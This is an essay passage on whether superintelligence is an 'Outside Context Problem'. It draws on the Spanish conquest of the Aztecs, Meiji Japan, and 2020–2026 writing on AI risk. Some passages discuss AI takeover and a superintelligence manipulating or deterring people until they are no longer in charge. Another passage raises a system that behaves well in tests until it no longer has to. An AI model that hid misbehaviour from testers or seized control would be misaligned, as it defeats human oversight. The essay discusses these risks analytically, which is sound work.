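Japan had advantages that the Mexica lacked. Dutch traders at Nagasaki had warned the shogunate that Perry was coming, and educated Japanese knew that Britain had recently beaten China. Japanese smiths had copied Portuguese guns in the 1540s, so the country already had iron and gunpowder to build on as it caught up. Perry wanted trade, supplies for American ships and protection for shipwrecked sailors, which left the Japanese time to reorganise. The historian Hugh Thomas suggested that the Mexica, with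 better luck, might have had a Meiji era of their own. Townsend finds this unbelievable, given how far behind they were in technology.

### Later uses of the analogy

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares return to the Aztecs in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They use Spanish guns to illustrate how a more advanced opponent can win by means its victims would not have thought possible, which is an example of cognitive uncontainability. The example is fair as a point about prediction, since nobody in Tenochtitlan in 1516 could have described a gun. It fits the war itself less well, because by the time the city fell its defenders had watched these weapons for many months, captured some and found ways to partly counter them.

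Other writers have relied on the difference in power. A catalogue of precedents for AI catastrophe from January 2026 groups Cortés, Pizarro and the Portuguese with the Normans in England and the East India Company in India. It argues that a superintelligence would have a far larger advantage in planning and foresight than Cortés had, so it too could start with few resources. The catalogue's examples of conquest are all successes, so they show that small forces can win but not how often. In one case that resembles Tlaxcala, a Chinese general let the Manchus through the Great Wall in 1644 to help him fight rebels who had taken Beijing. The Manchus stayed and ruled China for more than two and a half centuries.

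The history is therefore much stronger evidence of a gap in power than of a failure to understand. The Mexica understood what they were facing within months, but they still lost because they could not make what they needed before the city fell. The Japanese also faced a wide gap, but they had something to build on and their visitors wanted less. The Spaniards' allies misunderstood Spanish intentions for longer, and they had good reason to think they were winning.

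## Whether superintelligence is outside our context: the debate from 2020 to 2026

Whether superintelligence is an Outside Context Problem depends partly on how much incomprehension the term requires. Banks's idea requires only that a society have no ready answer. Orange Pill Wiki's *Outside Context Problem*, a machine-written encyclopedia entry that applies the term to AI by name, also requires that the society be unable to understand the problem with the tools of thought it has developed. The fall of Tenochtitlan would not meet this stricter test, because the Mexica understood Spanish weapons within months and still lost. Superintelligence could also meet Banks's condition without meeting the stricter one.

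### Banks and other aliens

The entry also calls the phrase a term of art in AI governance, which seems overstated. Writers on AI who borrow from Banks often use the Minds or the alien object instead, and some who want an image of strangers arriving take one from another novelist.

In *What Is It Like to Be a Superintelligent Machine?*, the science writer John Horgan (2026) wondered what such a machine would think about. He was reading *Excession* when he wrote the piece in February 2026, but he did not mention the Outside Context Problem. He started from "metamatics", the mathematical language in which the Minds explore imaginary worlds, and from the film *Her*, in which a chatbot leaves her human lover because she has outgrown him. Both stories assume that the machines will go where people cannot follow. Horgan guessed that even a godlike computer would eventually ask why anything exists,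 find no answer and "go bonkers". He admitted that the idea came from a drug trip in 1981, so it is not evidence about AI. But it retains an easily overlooked idea from the novel, that a superintelligence can meet something outside its own context.

In *The Aliens Have Landed, and We Created Them*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2023) called GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, an "inhuman intelligence" that people had trained to sound like themselves. He wrote that we are in effect building the aliens ourselves, so they don't have to travel here. His aliens come from Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest*, and he mentioned neither Banks nor the term "Outside Context Problem". He opened with Yudkowsky's prediction that a superhuman AI would kill everyone, but the danger he stressed was that people would use language models to deceive each other until their societies tore themselves apart.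 Societies already have some experience of that kind of danger from propaganda and social media.

Ferguson turned to Banks three years later, after Elon Musk told *The Economist* that his ideas about AI's effects came from the Culture novels. Musk expected AI to exceed the sum of human intelligence in around five years and to make work optional. In *Elon's Favorite Sci-Fi Prophet Was Wrong*, Ferguson (2026) answered that the Culture depends on two very unlikely assumptions about AI: that it brings limitless abundance, and that its priorities match those of many humanoid species. This column does concern superintelligence, but Ferguson is arguing against Banks's utopia, not his idea of the Outside Context Problem.

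*SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), a project to improve the behaviour of robots, draws on decisions that machines make in fiction. One is a ship's choice to enter the region around the Excession with "little to no understanding" of the conditions there. The entry for this decision does not use Banks's term "Outside Context Problem".

### An event with a name

An obvious objection to calling superintelligence an outside context problem is that people have expected it since Good wrote about an intelligence explosion in 1965. Some sceptics even treat this familiarity as a reason to doubt the danger. *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a Persuasion article that criticises proposals to ban superintelligence, argues that everyone knows the scenario because science fiction keeps repeating it. That may explain why people find the story easy to believe, but it does not show that the story is false.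 H. G. Wells, for example, wrote about atomic bombs three decades before anyone built one.

The usual reply is that people had a name for the event but did not foresee its methods. Ferguson unintentionally illustrates this in a 2023 column that mentions a defence computer that starts a nuclear war, exploited software pets, invaders from another star, and carnivorous plants farmed for oil. These scenarios cannot all be good guides to the same event. Like the citizens of the Culture, a society that has imagined a dozen incompatible arrivals has a list of candidates, and the real one may not be on it.

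This reply also weakens confident predictions of disaster. Kornetzke (2026), in *Morning Musings on AI Superintelligence*, shares the fear of superintelligence but objects to the jump from "vastly more intelligent than us" to extermination. He argues that if the machine has strategies we cannot imagine, we cannot assume it will choose to kill us. It might negotiate, deter us, manipulate us, make itself indispensable or leave for somewhere with more energy and raw material. This is a fair argument against certainty, but several of his alternatives would still leave people alive and no longer in charge, much like Banks's islanders.

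Naming the event is still useful because people can then watch for it. AI companies and governments test new models for dangerous abilities, whereas the islanders in Banks's example never looked out for steamships. But testers can only design tests for abilities that somebody has thought of.

### Made by people

It seems odd to describe an AI system as coming from outside, because people build these systems and train them largely on human writing, whereas the islanders had no part in building the steamship.

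The standard answer is that the builders do not fully understand what they have built. Engineers choose the data, the network's design and the training procedure. The procedure then adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody chooses the individual numbers. Researchers have to work out afterwards what the system has learned.

A superintelligence might differ from us in how it divides up the world as well as in how much it knows. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) takes up this possibility for language models, beginning with Stanisław Lem's novel *Solaris*, in which scientists can study a sentient ocean only through the shapes and visitors it produces. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that no single scale measures intelligence. On this account, even the most capable systems will sometimes fail at seemingly obvious tasks, which does not show that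 they lack general intelligence. Nor does a high IQ test score show that a system has broad abilities.

An uneven intelligence would be harder to recognise as dangerous than a steamship, because people could always point to something it did badly. Its weaknesses might also give people a way to resist it. Researchers can copy a present-day model, run the copies thousands of times, alter its internal workings and see what changes, which the Mexica could not do with a captured cannon. So the gaps in researchers' understanding do not put today's systems outside our context, though nobody knows whether these methods would work on a system that understood the methods better than its makers did.

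A shared origin is also weak evidence of shared purposes. Cortés and Moctezuma had conflicting purposes even though both were human. *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* points out that people whose values differ only slightly are often bitter enemies, and that cultures that developed separately have often refused to see each other as human.

The carnivorous plants in Ferguson's column may be a better image than his aliens for a danger of our own making. They come from John Wyndham's *The Day of the Triffids*, in which people farm the plants for profit and keep them under control until most of humanity goes blind. People then lose the advantage that made the triffids safe to keep, even though the plants are no stronger than before. People could lose a similar advantage over AI because the machines improved.

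### Goals we could not state

Because people build AI, they have a chance to choose its goals. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer doubts that this would be enough with a true superintelligence. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, he sets aside the familiar worry that the machine would ignore its instructions and asks what instructions we could sensibly give it. It would probably have options that no human could imagine, which by definition he cannot list. So he imagines that ants have somehow aligned humans with their interests, so that the humans do what the ants want as the ants understand it. He then writes seven short memoirs by these humans.

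At first the humans build bridges for the ants' colony and spear anteaters. When the ants start dying of a disease, the humans do not know what to do, because they have only worked on tasks that ants can understand.

More freedom brings a different problem. In the second memoir, humans enjoy killing anteaters, so they breed the animals on enormous farms and release them beside the ant colonies to spear them. Some of the anteaters eat many ants first. The ants would hate this if they understood it, but they could not have forbidden it because they have no concept of a farm. Conitzer thinks we might never find out what had gone wrong in such a case, though discussions of AI often present these failures as ones a designer could have foreseen, as when a machine turns everything into paperclips.

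The next three memoirs let the humans study the world but restrict what they do about it. The restrictions are meant to prevent the anteater farms, but they also stop the humans from curing a fungus that attacks the ants, even though the humans identify it. In one memoir, they may take only the kinds of action they always took, so they go on building bridges for fewer and fewer ants. In another, they may only pass on information, and they manage to tell the ants where food is but cannot explain infection. In the third, they may act only in ways that ants would recognise, so they can steer an infected ant away from the nest but may not develop an antifungal drug.

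In the sixth memoir the humans may do anything except change what the ants hold sacred, such as the anthill. They fill Mars with laboratories and work on moving the Earth to safety as the sun ages. The ants stay where they are, although they might have liked to live on other planets in slightly different hills. In the last memoir a council tries to work out what ants would want if they understood everything that humans understand. It decides that some ants should travel at close to the speed of light, so that other colonies seem to them to develop faster, but its members disagree even about this. Conitzer is not sure the council's question has any meaning, because an ant that could understand the choice would be a different creature.

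People can state a goal only in concepts they have. If the best and worst options fall outside those concepts, their instructions will either rule out both or leave the choice to the machine. The islanders had a different problem, because they could understand that the steamship's crew wanted obedience and tax. Conitzer's humans are completely loyal to the ants, but the ants can neither ask for the cure nor object to the farms. An obedient superintelligence could therefore be an Outside Context Problem even by the stricter standard.

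The comparison with ants may exaggerate our helplessness. Unlike ants, people can at least recognize that they would want other things if they knew more, and they can learn. An islander's grandchild could become a ship's engineer. Conitzer considers whether people, with enough effort and help from AI, could follow whatever it discovered. He sees no grounds for confidence that they could, noting that people still lack an intuitive grasp of quantum physics a century after its discovery. But physicists calculate with quantum theory very precisely and engineers use it to build lasers, so people may be able to choose sensibly about things they understand only in part.

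He also suspects that many alignment researchers have a milder case in mind. An AI might outdo people at engineering while understanding less than they do in other ways, or imitate them well without much depth. Instructions in human concepts could work for such systems, which include today's. For the extreme case, he thinks we would have to face some of the hardest questions in philosophy, such as whether there are moral facts. Only if there are could a superintelligence discover them and use them to fill in what our instructions left out.

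### A slow arrival

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the idea that superintelligence will arrive suddenly. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. They separate the invention of new methods from the slower work of turning them into products, getting people to use them and reorganising firms around them. Factories took about forty years to gain much from electric motors, because their owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. If AI spreads in the same way, institutions will have time to adapt, and people can stay in control by limiting the powers they give AI.

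Venkatesh Rao's *Life After AI* begins with Lindisfarne, which, like the setting of Banks's example, is an island. Saints spread Christianity from Lindisfarne, off the coast of northern England, from the seventh century onwards, and Christianity and the local institutions slowly changed each other. But the island is also famous for the Viking raid of 793, after which the scholar Alcuin wrote that nobody had thought such an attack from the sea possible. Its history therefore gives an example of both gradual, mutual change and an outside context problem.

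Some evidence suggests that AI has arrived without a clear date, more like the saints than the Vikings. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports a 2026 comment in *Nature* by Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues, who argue that today's AI is already generally intelligent by reasonable standards. If they are right, one of the most widely anticipated events in technology has already happened, and people still disagree about whether and when it did.

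The AI researcher Joanna Bryson also denies that superintelligence will arrive at a single moment. In *AI will not "launch" again*, Bryson (2026) wrote in September that AI would not "launch" in the next six months, and suggested that superintelligence has been under way for as long as people have had writing. But she does not conclude from this gradual change that institutions are keeping up. She describes inequality so extreme that governments have difficulty regulating corporations, and complains that people are not responding fast enough to this and other crises.

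Those who expect a sharper break answer that progress may speed up. *The Problem* (2024), a statement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the nonprofit Yudkowsky founded, predicts an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI this decade. It argues in part that AI will go far beyond human level soon after reaching it. When *The Problem* appeared on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that computers had not quickly surpassed people in chess, mathematics, essay writing or programming. Another agreed with the basic argument but conceded that the wording was "decidedly hyperbolic".

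The speed depends on the starting point. Computers played full games of chess in the 1950s but did not beat the world champion in a match until 1997. In Go, a program first beat a professional on equal terms in October 2015 and beat one of the world's best players five months later.

AI research differs from both games because success at it could make further progress faster. Suppose a legislature needs three years to pass a law on AI. If research suddenly ran four times as fast, the law would apply to systems that would otherwise have been twelve years away. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that faster research does not make hospitals or courts adopt its inventions any faster. This is a good reply as long as an AI has only the powers people give it, but the main dispute is whether that would remain true of a superintelligence.

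A change can also be gradual for some people and sudden for others. Engineers took generations to get from the first steam engines to ocean-going steamships, but the islanders saw only the result. If AI companies keep their strongest models to themselves, the public could be in the islanders' position even though the companies' own engineers watched every step.

### Evidence so far

AI systems have begun to make discoveries. In the AI research newsletter *Import AI 480*, Clark describes how an AI start-up proved a conjecture in quantum physics. He thinks it is quickly becoming unremarkable for computers to add to human knowledge. Such results do not put present systems outside our context by the stricter standard, at least in mathematics, because experts can check proofs they did not find. A much more capable system might produce proofs too long or too numerous for anyone to follow.

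People who expect superintelligence still do not know when it will come. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute will not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if such AI were still two decades away. Better forecasts would not settle whether superintelligence is outside our context, because we could know when it will arrive without knowing what methods it would use.

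Tests of present systems cannot settle the question either, because a more capable system might behave well until it no longer had to. Arbital compares early testing to drawing samples from one barrel to learn about another, which works only as far as the barrels are alike. *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* takes this too far, because a model that misbehaved in tests would at least give people a reason to expect trouble with a stronger one.

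The United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents in September 2026, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control". Rival governments can evidently discuss the danger before a catastrophe forces them to. But to keep a promise of human control over superintelligence, they would need a way to tell whether people were still in control, and neither government has described one.
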